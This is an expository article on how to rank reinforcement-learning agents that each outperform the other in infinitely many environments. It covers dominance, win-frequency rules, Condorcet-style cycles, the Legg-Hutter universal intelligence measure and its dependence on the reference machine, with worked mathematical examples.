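# Comparing reinforcement-learning agents that each win in infinitely many environments, and the free-ultrafilter solution

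## Agents, environments and winning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents which act, receive numerical rewards, and try to collect as much reward as they can. To find out which of two agents is more capable, one can run both in the same environments, such as board games, mazes or trading simulations, and see which collects more reward. If there are infinitely many environments, this may not settle the question, because each agent may do better than the other in infinitely many of them.

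In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted to define intelligence in a way that would apply to any machine. They took it to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed the goals as rewards. They gave each agent a single number, its expected rewards summed over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) dropped the number and asked only which of two agents is more intelligent. He treated environments as voters in an election and decided the result with a free ultrafilter, a device from mathematical logic that determines which sets of voters are enough to win. In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021, since revised), Alexander and Pedersen asked whether such comparisons still hold when agents are moved from one formal version of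 reinforcement learning to another. In all this work, "intelligent" has the narrow meaning of good at extracting reward, which is what one would want to know about a general-purpose machine before using it for many different tasks.

### How an agent and an environment interact

The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment goes first. It issues a reward, which is a real number, and an observation, which is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The agent replies with an action, which is also a natural number. The environment then issues another reward and observation, the agent takes another action, and this continues for ever. An observation can encode a camera image or a page of text, because any computer file is one long binary number.

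Both sides are fixed rules. In Alexander's definition an environment is a function $e$ that takes the actions so far and returns the next reward and observation. An agent is a function $A$ that takes the rewards and observations so far and returns the next action. Running $A$ in $e$ produces, step by step,

$$(r_1, o_1) = e(\,), \qquad a_1 = A(r_1, o_1),$$

$$(r_2, o_2) = e(a_1), \qquad a_2 = A(r_1, o_1, r_2, o_2),$$

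$$(r_3, o_3) = e(a_1, a_2), \qquad a_3 = A(r_1, o_1, r_2, o_2, r_3, o_3),$$

and so on. The empty brackets in the first line mean that the environment moves before it has received any action. The agent's own past actions are missing from its inputs, but it loses nothing by this, since a deterministic agent can work out what it did from what it received.

The total reward of $A$ in $e$ is the infinite sum $r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots$. Agent $A$ outperforms agent $B$ in $e$ if $A$'s total is strictly larger than $B$'s. In each environment, either $A$ outperforms $B$, $B$ outperforms $A$, or their totals are equal.

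An agent in this sense can learn within an environment, because its rule may depend on the whole history. For example, it might try action 1 for ten turns and switch to action 2 if the rewards were low. But it enters each environment with the same rule and an empty history, so it carries nothing over from one to the next. Alexander contrasts this with chess players under the Elo rating system, who improve or decline from game to game.

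Legg and Hutter allow both agents and environments to involve chance. In their Two Coins Game, the environment tosses two coins each round, the agent guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up, and a correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the agent's best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. A more elaborate agent counts the outcomes and changes its guess if the coins look biased. With chance involved, "total reward" has to mean expected total reward. Alexander excludes chance from both agents and environments, so each comparison is between two ordinary sums. This restriction may do more than simplify the comparison, because Alexander and Pedersen set out a criterion for translating one version of reinforcement learning into another and proved that, at least for whole-number rewards, certain deterministic and stochastic versions cannot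 meet it.

Endless interaction and infinitely many environments are idealisations. Alexander defends them by comparing them to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of computation, which have infinite memory and unlimited running time although no physical computer has either.

### Why the totals must converge

An endless series of rewards need not have a total. In an environment that ignores the agent and gives 1 point every turn, which Alexander describes as a "sensory-deprivational paradise", every agent's running total grows without limit, so no agent gets a definite total or more than any other agent. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) describes a different failure, in which the environment responds to the agent's actions with rewards of −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on. The running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever, so there is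 no sum to compare.

Alexander therefore admits an environment only if the total reward converges to a finite number for every agent. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent plays action 1, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always plays 0 gets a total of 0, and an agent that plays 1 exactly five times gets 5. But an agent that plays 1 forever has no finite total, which alone disqualifies the environment.

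A video game is a more natural example. The observation is the image on the screen, the action is a combination of buttons, and the reward is the change in the displayed score since the last turn. These rewards add up to the latest score, so the total converges whenever the score does. Alexander notes that this would happen if the game cannot go on for ever, or if its score never falls and has an upper limit.

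He presents the convergence requirement as a simplification that he could lift with more tedious mathematics. Legg and Hutter had a second reason for restricting the rewards, which is that the better agent can depend on how long the agents run. They describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, and another that spends its first 80 turns exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 points and the second 36. The two draw level at turn 640, and after 1,000 turns the second leads by roughly 936 to 900. If they run forever, both totals are infinite.

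The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies the reward of turn $i$ by $\gamma^i$, where $\gamma$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The discounted sum is finite as long as the rewards are bounded. But $\gamma$ also determines how far ahead it is useful to plan. At $\gamma = 0.95$ the effective horizon is about 20 turns, and for any horizon there are tasks that need a longer one. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without such a parameter, so they instead required that the total reward from any environment never exceed 1. Any preference for early or late reward then comes from how the environment distributes its rewards over time.

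One can object that the real world has no such cap. Legg and Hutter answer that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world and strictly belongs to a separate goal system, which could keep to the cap whatever happens in the world. This answer seems fair for machines whose rewards an engineer designs. Alexander requires only that each total be finite, with no common ceiling. This weaker condition is enough for him because his comparison never adds rewards from different environments.

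### The numbered environments

A very simple family of environments is enough to produce the problem. Environment $n$ shows the agent the number $n$. If the agent's first action is $k$, the environment pays $k$ points, and after that it pays nothing. In the notation above,

$$e_n(\,) = (0, n), \qquad e_n(a_1) = (a_1, n), \qquad e_n(a_1, \ldots, a_i) = (0, n) \ \text{ for } i \geq 2.$$

An agent's total in environment $n$ is $0 + a_1 + 0 + 0 + \cdots = a_1$, which is finite whatever the agent does, so all of these environments satisfy Alexander's definition. An agent's score list is the sequence of its totals in environments 0, 1, 2 and so on. The agent that always plays 7 has the score list 7, 7, 7, …, and the agent that repeats the number shown to it has 0, 1, 2, 3, ….

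Every infinite list of natural numbers is the score list of some agent. To prove this, let $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ be any such list, and define an agent by

$$A_s(r_1, o_1, \ldots, r_i, o_i) = s_{o_1}.$$

This agent's first action is the list entry at the position given by its first observation. In environment $n$ the first observation is $n$, so the agent plays $s_n$ and receives a total reward of $s_n$. This holds for every $n$, so the score list of $A_s$ is the list we started from. The list may contain 0, because 0 counts as an action in Alexander's model. Conversely, every entry in a score list is a first action, which is a natural number. The score lists are therefore exactly the infinite lists of natural numbers.

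An agent's scores in the first million environments therefore put no constraint on its score in the next one. There is no best agent, because adding 1 to every entry of an agent's score list gives the list of another agent that beats it in every environment. Alexander's definition does not require agents to be computable, and some are not. For example, one agent's list has a 1 in place $n$ if the $n$th computer program eventually halts and a 0 if it does not, and no program can produce that list. The rewards are unbounded only to keep the arithmetic simple. If the environments gave $k/(k+1)$ points instead of $k$, every total would stay below 1 and every comparison between two agents would come out the same.

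Agents A and B are both easy to program. Agent A plays 1 if the first number it sees is even and 0 if it is odd. Agent B does the reverse.

| Environment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Score of B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |

There are infinitely many environments, numbered from 0. A outperforms B by one point in every even-numbered environment, and B outperforms A by one point in every odd-numbered one.

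Alexander proves that measuring intelligence in a single environment, however well chosen, would be a poor substitute for using the infinite list. Any agent, however sophisticated, takes some sequence of actions $a_1, a_2, a_3, \ldots$ in a given environment $e$. A second agent can play the same sequence while ignoring everything it receives, and it will earn the same total in $e$. If performance in $e$ were the whole of intelligence, every agent would be exactly as intelligent as some agent that ignores its surroundings. In environment 0, for instance, agent A earns its point by checking whether a number is even, and an agent that always plays 1 earns the same point.

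### Measuring one agent and comparing two

Legg and Hutter measure each agent separately by assigning it a real number. The order of these numbers ranks the agents. The ranking is transitive because if A's number is larger than B's and B's is larger than C's, then A's is larger than C's. This is a property of real numbers, so it requires no proof about agents. The hard part is justifying the numbers, which, with infinitely many environments, means justifying some way of weighing the environments against each other.

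A comparator takes two agents and determines which is more capable, or that they are equal, without scoring either. Direct comparison predates Alexander's paper. Hutter's 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, defined an "intelligence order relation", and Legg and Hutter describe their measure as a derivative of it. One agent ranks at least as high as another in this order if it has the higher expected reward in every circumstance, with the expectation taken over a fixed weighted mixture of environments. If each of two agents does better in some circumstance, the relation ranks neither above the other. The relation also requires a weighting of environments, as Legg and Hutter's measure does.

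A comparator that gives a verdict on every pair of agents may still be non-transitive. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that always plays paper beats one that always plays rock, which beats one that always plays scissors, which in turn beats the paper program. "Beats" can therefore compare any two of these programs but can't rank all three. Alexander remarks that many practical methods for comparing agents are non-transitive in this way, so anyone who compares agents directly has to prove that their method is transitive.

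## Why two agents can each win infinitely often, and why simple rules fail to rank them

The two agents that split the numbered environments, one winning on the even numbers and the other on the odd, are a typical pair. If every environment that fits Alexander's definition counts, any two different deterministic agents each outperform the other in infinitely many environments.

### Mutual victory is the normal case

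To prove this, let $P$ and $Q$ be two different agents. They are different functions, so there is some finite sequence of rewards and observations after which they act differently. Take a shortest such sequence, $r_1, o_1, \ldots, r_m, o_m$, and let $p$ be the action that $P$ takes after it and $q$ the action that $Q$ takes. For each natural number $n$, define an environment by

$$e_n(a_1, \ldots, a_i) = \begin{cases} (r_{i+1}, o_{i+1}) & \text{if } i < m, \\ (1, n) & \text{if } i = m \text{ and } a_m = p, \\ (0, n) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

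This environment issues the chosen sequence whatever the agent does. It then pays 1 point if the agent's $m$th action was $p$, and nothing if it was any other action. After that it pays nothing and shows the number $n$ for ever. Both agents receive the whole sequence, and $P$ replies with $p$ while $Q$ replies with $q$. Their totals are therefore

$$P: \; r_1 + \cdots + r_m + 1, \qquad Q: \; r_1 + \cdots + r_m.$$

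Every other agent gets one of these two totals, so the total always converges, as Alexander requires. Each value of $n$ gives a different environment, so $P$ outperforms $Q$ in infinitely many of them. If the environments reward $q$ instead of $p$, $Q$ outperforms $P$ in infinitely many.

Suppose one agent always plays 0, and a second does the same unless its first ten observations are all 5, in which case it plays 1. One could run them in a great many environments without seeing a difference. But in an environment that shows 5 ten times, the first agent does better if playing 0 is then rewarded, and the second does better if playing 1 is. Similarly, an excellent chess program loses to an agent that always plays 0 in infinitely many environments, because infinitely many environments reward playing 0 when the chess program would do something else.

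These environments differ only in what they show after the last reward, but they could be made more varied, since the idle ending only keeps the proof short. It can be replaced with any environment in which every agent's total lies between 0 and ½, such as a video game with its scores scaled down, started after the agent's $m$th action. If the reward for $p$ is also given, $P$ finishes at least half a point ahead whatever happens in the game. Each side can therefore include as many different tasks as we like, although the reward for a single action still decides the winner in all of them.

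Mutual victory resembles a well-known result about search algorithms, which look for the lowest value of an unknown function by evaluating it at one point after another. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, assumed finitely many points and possible values, and therefore finitely many functions. They proved that any two algorithms perform equally well on average over all these functions if every function has equal weight and both algorithms evaluate the same number of distinct points. The smallest interesting case has two points, left and right, each with the value 0 or 1, which gives four functions. One algorithm evaluates the left point first, and the other evaluates the right point first. After one evaluation, each has found a lower value than the other on one function, and they tie on the other two.

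If two algorithms have equal average scores over a finite set of functions, one that does better on some functions must do worse on others, but the two need not win equally often. Suppose one algorithm scores 2, 3, 4, …, 10, 1 on ten functions and another scores 1, 2, 3, …, 9, 10. Their averages are equal because the scores are the same in a different order, but the first algorithm wins on nine of the ten functions. Wolpert and Macready discuss the possibility that one algorithm may be slightly better on many functions and much worse on a few.

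Their theorem does not extend to an infinite list of environments, because the environments cannot all have the same weight. The weights would add up to infinity if each were the same positive number, and to zero if each were zero. The proof of mutual victory does not average anything, so it avoids this difficulty but also does not show whether the two agents' wins balance.

### Dominance and counting

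A cautious rule, called dominance, ranks one agent above another only if the first never earns less than the second and earns more in at least one environment. These rankings are hard to dispute, and they are transitive. Over the full range of environments, however, dominance never ranks one agent above a different one, because each earns more than the other in some environment.

In the theory of general agents, an agent is called Pareto optimal if no other agent dominates it. Hutter's 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* described Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal, and proved that it holds for agents that maximise expected reward over a weighted mixture of environments. The best known of these agents is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal of an agent for all computable environments.

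Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, then proved that in the class of all computable environments every agent is Pareto optimal, including one that does nothing useful. Given an agent and a challenger that supposedly dominates it, they take a shortest history after which the two choose different actions and build a "buddy environment" that replays it. If the next action is the agent's, the environment gives a reward of 1 on every turn from then on, and otherwise it gives 0 forever. Discounting keeps the total finite. The agent therefore beats the challenger in this environment, so the challenger does not dominate it. The buddy environment is computable even if the agent is not, since its program needs to store only one finite history and one action. The mutual-victory proof varies this construction to obtain infinitely many environments won by each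 agent. Leike repeated the result in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and again concluded that Pareto optimality is not a useful criterion.

Dominance can rank some agents if we consider fewer environments. In the numbered environments, the agent that always plays 8 dominates the agent that always plays 7. But a single bad result is enough to prevent dominance. An agent that scores a million in every numbered environment except environment 3, where it scores 0, does not dominate the agent that always plays 1. Mutual victory is not rare in the numbered environments either. Suppose a fair coin decides, separately for each agent and each environment, whether the agent plays 0 or 1. The first agent then has a one-in-four chance of winning any given environment, so the chance that it wins none of the next $m$ environments is $(3/4)^m$, which approaches zero as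 $m$ grows. The same is true of the second agent, and therefore each agent wins infinitely often with probability 1.

Counting wins doesn't help rank the agents. Two infinite sets have the same size, in the usual mathematical sense, if their members pair off with none left over. The even numbers pair off with the odd numbers, 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on, so the even and odd agents have equally many wins, which seems fair. But the multiples of a million also pair off with all the remaining numbers, so an agent that wins only in every millionth environment has as many wins as an opponent that wins in all the others.

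Counting wins across all environments, instead of only the numbered ones, still fails to rank agents. In the mutual-victory proof, the observations after the reward could be any infinite sequence of natural numbers. There are as many such sequences as there are real numbers, so each agent beats the other in at least that many environments. The total number of environments is no larger, so any two different agents tie.

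### Allowing finitely many exceptions

Dominance fails partly because one environment can block it. A natural repair is to call $P$ more capable than $Q$ if $P$ outperforms $Q$ in all but finitely many environments. The set of environments that $P$ wins is then called cofinite. Under this rule, the agent that scores a million everywhere except in environment 3 does rank above the agent that always plays 1.

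The cofinite rule is transitive. Suppose $P$ scores more than $Q$ in every environment outside a finite set $F$, and $Q$ scores more than $R$ in every environment outside a finite set $G$. Then $P$ scores more than $R$ in every environment outside $F \cup G$, which is also finite.

The cofinite rule ranks one agent above another only if it wins in all but finitely many environments. The even and odd agents each lose infinitely often, so the rule cannot rank them. It also cannot rank two agents when one wins everywhere except in every millionth environment. Over the full range of environments, two agents each beat the other infinitely often, so the cofinite rule fails to rank them, just as dominance does.

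Even when the cofinite rule ranks two agents, the ranking may not be the one that someone comparing real machines would want. Suppose one agent plays 0 in the first trillion numbered environments and 2 in all the others. The rule ranks it above an agent that always plays 1, but anyone who could run only the first trillion environments would see the agent that always plays 1 win every time. This is less troubling if no environment matters more than another, since there would then be little reason to care about how the agents compare in the first trillion in particular.

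### Choosing one environment

Agents can always be ranked by their total rewards in a single chosen environment, and the ranking is transitive because the totals are real numbers. But the ranking depends on which environment is chosen, since the mutual-victory proof shows that each of two agents beats the other in some environment.

A clever choice of environment does not help. By Alexander's lemma from the previous section, in any one environment, an agent that plays a fixed list of actions and ignores everything it receives can match any other agent's total. Alexander compares this with a remark by Sanghi and Dowe, who wrote a program that passes IQ tests. They thought the task was comparatively easy because giving such a test takes little more than a list of questions with known answers.

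Using several environments does not help either, as long as there are finitely many. For any agent $A$, let a second agent $B$ follow a table of what $A$ does in each of the chosen environments, and play 0 whenever it receives anything that is not in the table. In each chosen environment, $B$ receives and does the same things as $A$ would, so it gets the same score. Unlike an agent with a fixed list of actions, $B$ has to look at its observations, but only to find its place in the table. With infinitely many environments, the table could contain everything $A$ does, and $B$ might then be no different from $A$.

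Alexander and Pedersen grant that comparing agents in a single environment would make the mathematics very easy. They reject this approach because they think one environment should no more determine which agent is more intelligent than one dictator should run a democracy.

### How often each agent wins

The obvious way to use the whole list without letting any one environment decide is to compare how often each agent wins. If an agent's share of wins in the first $N$ environments approaches a fixed number as $N$ grows, that number is its limiting frequency of wins. The frequency rule calls the agent with the higher limiting frequency more capable. This rule does better than any so far. It ties the even and odd agents, whose frequencies are both one half, and it ranks an agent that wins in every millionth environment clearly below one that wins in all the others.

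The frequency depends, however, on the order of the list. Suppose one keeps exactly the same environments but lists nine even ones for each odd one:

$$0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 1, \; 18, 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 30, 32, 34, 3, \; \ldots$$

Every environment still appears exactly once, and neither agent's score in any environment has changed. But the even agent now wins nine tenths of the time, so it counts as more capable under the frequency rule. Listing nine odd environments for each even one would reverse the ranking. Anyone who uses this rule must therefore justify the order in which the environments are listed. They could list simple environments first, but they would need a standard of simplicity.

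Even with a fixed order, the limiting frequency may not exist. Let one agent play 1 if the number it sees has an odd number of binary digits and 0 otherwise, counting the number 0 as having no digits. Let a second agent do the reverse. The first agent wins in environment 1, in environments 4 to 7, in environments 16 to 31 and, in general, in the block that starts at $4^k$ and stops just before $2 \cdot 4^k$. Each block contains $4^k$ environments, so by the end of block $k$ the first agent has won

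$$1 + 4 + 16 + \cdots + 4^k = \frac{4^{k+1} - 1}{3}$$

of the first $2 \cdot 4^k$ environments, which is about two thirds. It then wins nothing until environment $4^{k+1}$, by which time its share has fallen to about one third.

| Environments so far | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins of the first agent | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 21 | 21 | 85 | 85 |
| Share | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.313 | 0.656 | 0.328 | 0.664 | 0.332 |

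The second agent wins in all the other environments, so its share swings by the same amount in the opposite direction. The first agent is ahead if we stop counting at 128 environments, but the second is ahead if we stop at 256.

A third difficulty remains even when the order is fixed and every frequency exists. Let three agents, X, Y and Z, score as follows, depending on the remainder when the environment's number is divided by 3:

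| Remainder | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

X outscores Y when the remainder is 0 or 2, Y outscores Z when it is 0 or 1, and Z outscores X when it is 1 or 2. Each of these happens two thirds of the time, so the frequency rule ranks X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory, in which every voter has a consistent ranking but the majority preferences form a cycle.

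Requiring a larger majority does not rule out cycles. With ten agents, for example, the first could score 10, 9, 8, …, 1 on environments whose numbers end in 0, 1, 2, …, 9. Each later agent has the previous agent's scores shifted by one place, so the second scores 9, 8, …, 1, 10. Each agent then beats the next on nine of the ten digits, and the last beats the first on nine of ten. The same construction with a hundred agents gives majorities of 99 in 100, and more agents bring the majority closer to 1, so cycles are possible at every threshold below 1.

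The rule becomes transitive if it requires a limiting frequency of exactly 1. If $P$ beats $Q$ and $Q$ beats $R$ under this rule, the environments in which $P$ fails to beat $Q$ or $Q$ fails to beat $R$ have combined frequency 0, so $P$ also beats $R$. This rule ranks somewhat more pairs of agents than the cofinite rule. For example, it can rank two agents when one wins everywhere except at the square numbers, because squares become ever rarer. But it cannot rank the even and odd agents, and it still depends on the order of the environments. In the squares example, listing a square after every non-square would lower the winning frequency to one half.

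Social choice theorists have met the same obstacles in trying to define majority rule for infinitely many voters. May's theorem (1952) shows that, with finitely many voters and two candidates, majority rule is the only method that treats voters alike, treats candidates alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. Fey (2004), in *May's Theorem with an infinite population*, found that extending this theorem depends on how one defines anonymity, the condition that voters are treated alike. He considered three versions and settled on one he called bounded anonymity, which let him measure most sets of voters by their limiting frequency. Surekha and Rao (2010), in *May's theorem in an infinite setting*, considered only sets of voters that have a limiting frequency. For these, they proved that majority rule is the only method that treats voters and candidates alike, responds to changed votes and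 ignores negligible sets of voters.

Such a restriction is reasonable for an economist who can say which coalitions are worth considering, but it is less helpful for comparing agents, because every list of natural numbers is the score list of some agent. So for any set of numbered environments, including the blocks above, there are two agents such that the first wins in exactly that set and the second wins in all the others. Both theorems also concern two candidates, so neither removes the cycle among X, Y and Z.

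### Why no ordinal rule can ignore the labels

A short proof shows that no rule based on wins and losses can give transitive verdicts and respect dominance without depending on the order of the list.

A rule is ordinal if it uses only which agent scored more in each environment, not by how much. Alexander defends ignoring the margins by pointing out that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that all rewards are multiplied by 10,000, and another where they are multiplied by 0.00001. A large margin may therefore reflect only the scale of an environment's rewards.

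Suppose an ordinal rule ranks any two agents, either placing one above the other as more capable or rating them equal. Suppose also that it treats the agents alike, so that swapping their score lists reverses the result, and that the result doesn't depend on how the environments are numbered. Let A and B be the even and odd agents, and let C score 2 in every even environment and 0 in every odd one.

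| Environment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Score of B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| Score of C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | … |

A wins the even-numbered environments and B wins the odd-numbered ones. If we swap the labels 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on, B wins the even environments and A wins the odd ones, so the two agents have changed places. The rule treats agents alike, so its ranking of A and B must reverse. But the rule also ignores labels, so the ranking must stay the same. This is possible only if the rule ranks A and B as equal.

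C also beats B in every even environment and loses to B in every odd one. An ordinal rule cannot distinguish this from the contest between A and B, so it ranks C and B as equal too. If equality is transitive, the rule must then rank A and C as equal. But C dominates A, because it never scores less than A and scores more in infinitely many environments.

Each simple rule avoids the contradiction by violating one of the conditions that produce it. Counting wins and comparing frequencies both rank C above A but tie each of them with B, so their ties are not transitive. The cofinite rule leaves A and B incomparable. This is arguably the right result, because two agents can be incomparable without being equal, and incomparability need not be transitive. Someone who takes this view can stop at dominance or the cofinite rule and accept that most pairs have no ranking. The contradiction arises only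 if we require a comparator, which must return a result for every pair.

Dropping the ordinal condition would let the rule take into account that C's scores are twice as large as A's, but the rule would still fail if it had to ignore every renumbering. Let D score 1 in environments 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on, and 0 in all others. Renumber the environments by exchanging 0 with 1, 4 with 3, 8 with 5, 12 with 7 and, in general, $4k$ with $2k + 1$, leaving 2, 6, 10 and the rest where they are. This exchanges the complete score lists of D and B, including the margins, so the rule must rank them equal. It must rank A and B equal for the same reason as before. By transitivity, A and D are then equal too, although A never does worse than D and does better in environments 2, 6, 10 and so on.

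The two proofs differ in how far they move environments along the list. The first moves each environment by only one place, which leaves every limiting frequency unchanged. The second moves environments further and further, which raises D's frequency of wins over B from one quarter to one half. Someone who accepts only the first kind of renumbering could still compare average scores along the list, which are ½ for A and B, 1 for C and ¼ for D, but an ordinal rule would still fail. A weighted sum, which gives each environment its own weight, avoids both contradictions because its result depends on the labels.

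A rule can depend on how environments are labeled without letting one environment decide the result. *Social Choice with Infinite Populations* (1997) contains a voting rule that has no dictator, although its result can change when voters exchange their preferences. With finitely many voters, the rule adopts the last voter's preference, which makes that voter a dictator, but an infinite population has no last voter. A free ultrafilter also depends on labels, since it must count either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered environments as a winning bloc.

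## Ranking agents by a weighted sum over environments

If a ranking must depend on how the environments are labelled, we can make that dependence explicit by giving each environment a weight. An agent's score is then the weighted sum of its total rewards across environments. Like any numerical score, this gives a complete and transitive ranking, and it also respects dominance if all the weights are positive. The best-known ranking of this kind is the Legg-Hutter measure, the main alternative to the free ultrafilter.

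### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

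The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of binary digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. For a string of a trillion random digits, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will print it. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

A program's length depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter fix a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, as the reference machine. They choose a machine on which no valid program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. If a coin toss determines each bit, a given program of $l$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-l}$. Any sequence of tosses begins with at most one valid program, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

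Rewards must also be bounded, or the weighted sum can be infinite. Suppose environments 0, 1, 2, … have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and action $k$ earns $k$ points. An agent that plays $2^{n+1}$ in environment $n$ adds 1 to its score in every environment, so its score is infinite. Awarding $k/(k+1)$ points instead would prevent this, but it can change the ranking, because a weighted sum depends on how much an agent wins by. Suppose one agent plays 3 in environment 0 and 0 everywhere else, and another always plays 1. If action $k$ earns $k$ points, the first agent leads by 3/2 to 1. If it earns $k/(k+1)$ points, the second leads by 1/2 to 3/8.

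Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, which says to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Many environments could have produced what an agent has seen so far, so it has to guess which one it is in. Legg and Hutter compare this to an IQ test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula $2k$ gives 10, but $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the first four numbers, and it gives 58. Anyone who answers 10 has used Occam's razor. If simple environments have more weight, agents that reason this way should do better on average.

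Intelligent agents may still fail in some environments. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner gives the player a $10 note for each "yes", but shoots the player for saying it in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter attribute this to luck and still consider "yes" the intelligent answer.

The measure gives sensible results for simple cases. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A basic learner that records which actions have led to reward after which observations gets a higher score because it can exploit regularities in many environments. But no program can compute $K$, so anyone using the measure has to approximate it. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of randomly generated environments and replacing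 $K$ with a computable quantity that also takes running time into account.

### The even and odd agents with weights

With the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, the even agent A and the odd agent B get

$$A: \; \tfrac12 + \tfrac18 + \tfrac1{32} + \cdots = \tfrac23, \qquad B: \; \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \tfrac1{64} + \cdots = \tfrac13,$$

so A ranks above B. Agent C, which scores 2 wherever A scores 1, gets 4/3 and ranks above both. The agents X, Y and Z, which formed a cycle under the frequency rule, get 16/7, 15/7 and 11/7, so X ranks above Y and Y above Z.

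If we swap the weights of environments 0 and 1, of 2 and 3, and so on, A's score falls to 1/3 and B's rises to 2/3, which reverses their ranking. The reversal comes only from changing which weight each environment gets. Once the weights are fixed, the order of summation doesn't affect the score, as *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* notes for the Legg-Hutter measure.

Kolmogorov weights would fall more slowly and less evenly than 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on. For instance, a short program can output the number 1,000,000, so environment 1,000,000 would get more weight than most of its neighbours.

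### The dominance of simple environments

One of Alexander's two complaints about the measure is that it is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. He points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits.

The figure of 100 is rough, because the amount of weight beyond it depends on the reference machine. But whenever the weights have a finite sum, some finite set of environments holds nearly all of it. With the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, the first ten environments hold 1023/1024 of the total. An agent that earns one point in environment 0 and nothing elsewhere scores 1/2, the same as an agent that earns nothing in environment 0 and one point in every other environment, since 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ⋯ = 1/2.

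A lookup table can therefore come close to any agent's score. Leike and Hutter proved that for every agent and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a computable agent whose score differs from the first agent's by less than $\varepsilon$. The computable agent copies the first agent's actions for a fixed number of turns and then repeats one arbitrary action forever. This works even for AIXI, which is not computable. Legg and Hutter would not object to such tables, since they answer a similar objection by saying that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

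The obvious reply to Alexander is that Occam's razor justifies giving simple environments more weight. Some concentration of weight is unavoidable, since infinitely many positive weights can have a finite sum only if they become very small. But Occam's razor doesn't determine how quickly the weights should fall as complexity increases. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit because a bit has two possible values. This is a natural convention, but someone who wants a machine for complicated tasks might reasonably prefer a slower decline.

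### The choice of reference machine

Alexander also complains that the measure depends on the reference machine, which Legg and Hutter acknowledge. If a translation program of $l$ bits lets one machine run the programs of another, switching to the first machine adds at most $l$ bits to any complexity. By this result, known as the invariance theorem, no weight falls by a factor of more than $2^l$.

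This is good enough for measuring the complexity of very long strings, but it does little to keep a ranking of agents stable. Swapping the weights of neighbouring environments reversed the order of A and B, even though each weight changed only by a factor of 2, or one bit. Now suppose two machines can each run the other's programs with a 10-bit translation program, and that no rewards are negative. Switching machines could divide one agent's score by up to $2^{10}$ and multiply another's by the same amount, so the theorem guarantees their order only if the higher score is more than $2^{20}$ (about a million) times the lower one.

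Legg and Hutter expected that switching from one simple machine to another would have only a minor effect on highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter studied what happens if there is no restriction on the machine. They used discounted rewards, scaled so that an agent's value in any environment lies between 0 and 1, and a somewhat larger class of environments. They stated their results for "universal mixtures", which are weighted combinations of all the environments in the class, and treated the choice of mixture as a choice of machine. For each mixture, an AIXI is an agent with the highest possible score. They proved that:

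- For every mixture $\xi$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is another mixture whose AIXI, when measured with $\xi$, scores less than $\varepsilon$ above the lowest possible score.
- For every AIXI and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a mixture that gives this AIXI a score of at most $\varepsilon$, although the highest possible score is at least $1 - \varepsilon$.
- For every computable agent and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a mixture that gives this agent a score less than $\varepsilon$ below the highest possible. This includes an agent that does nothing.

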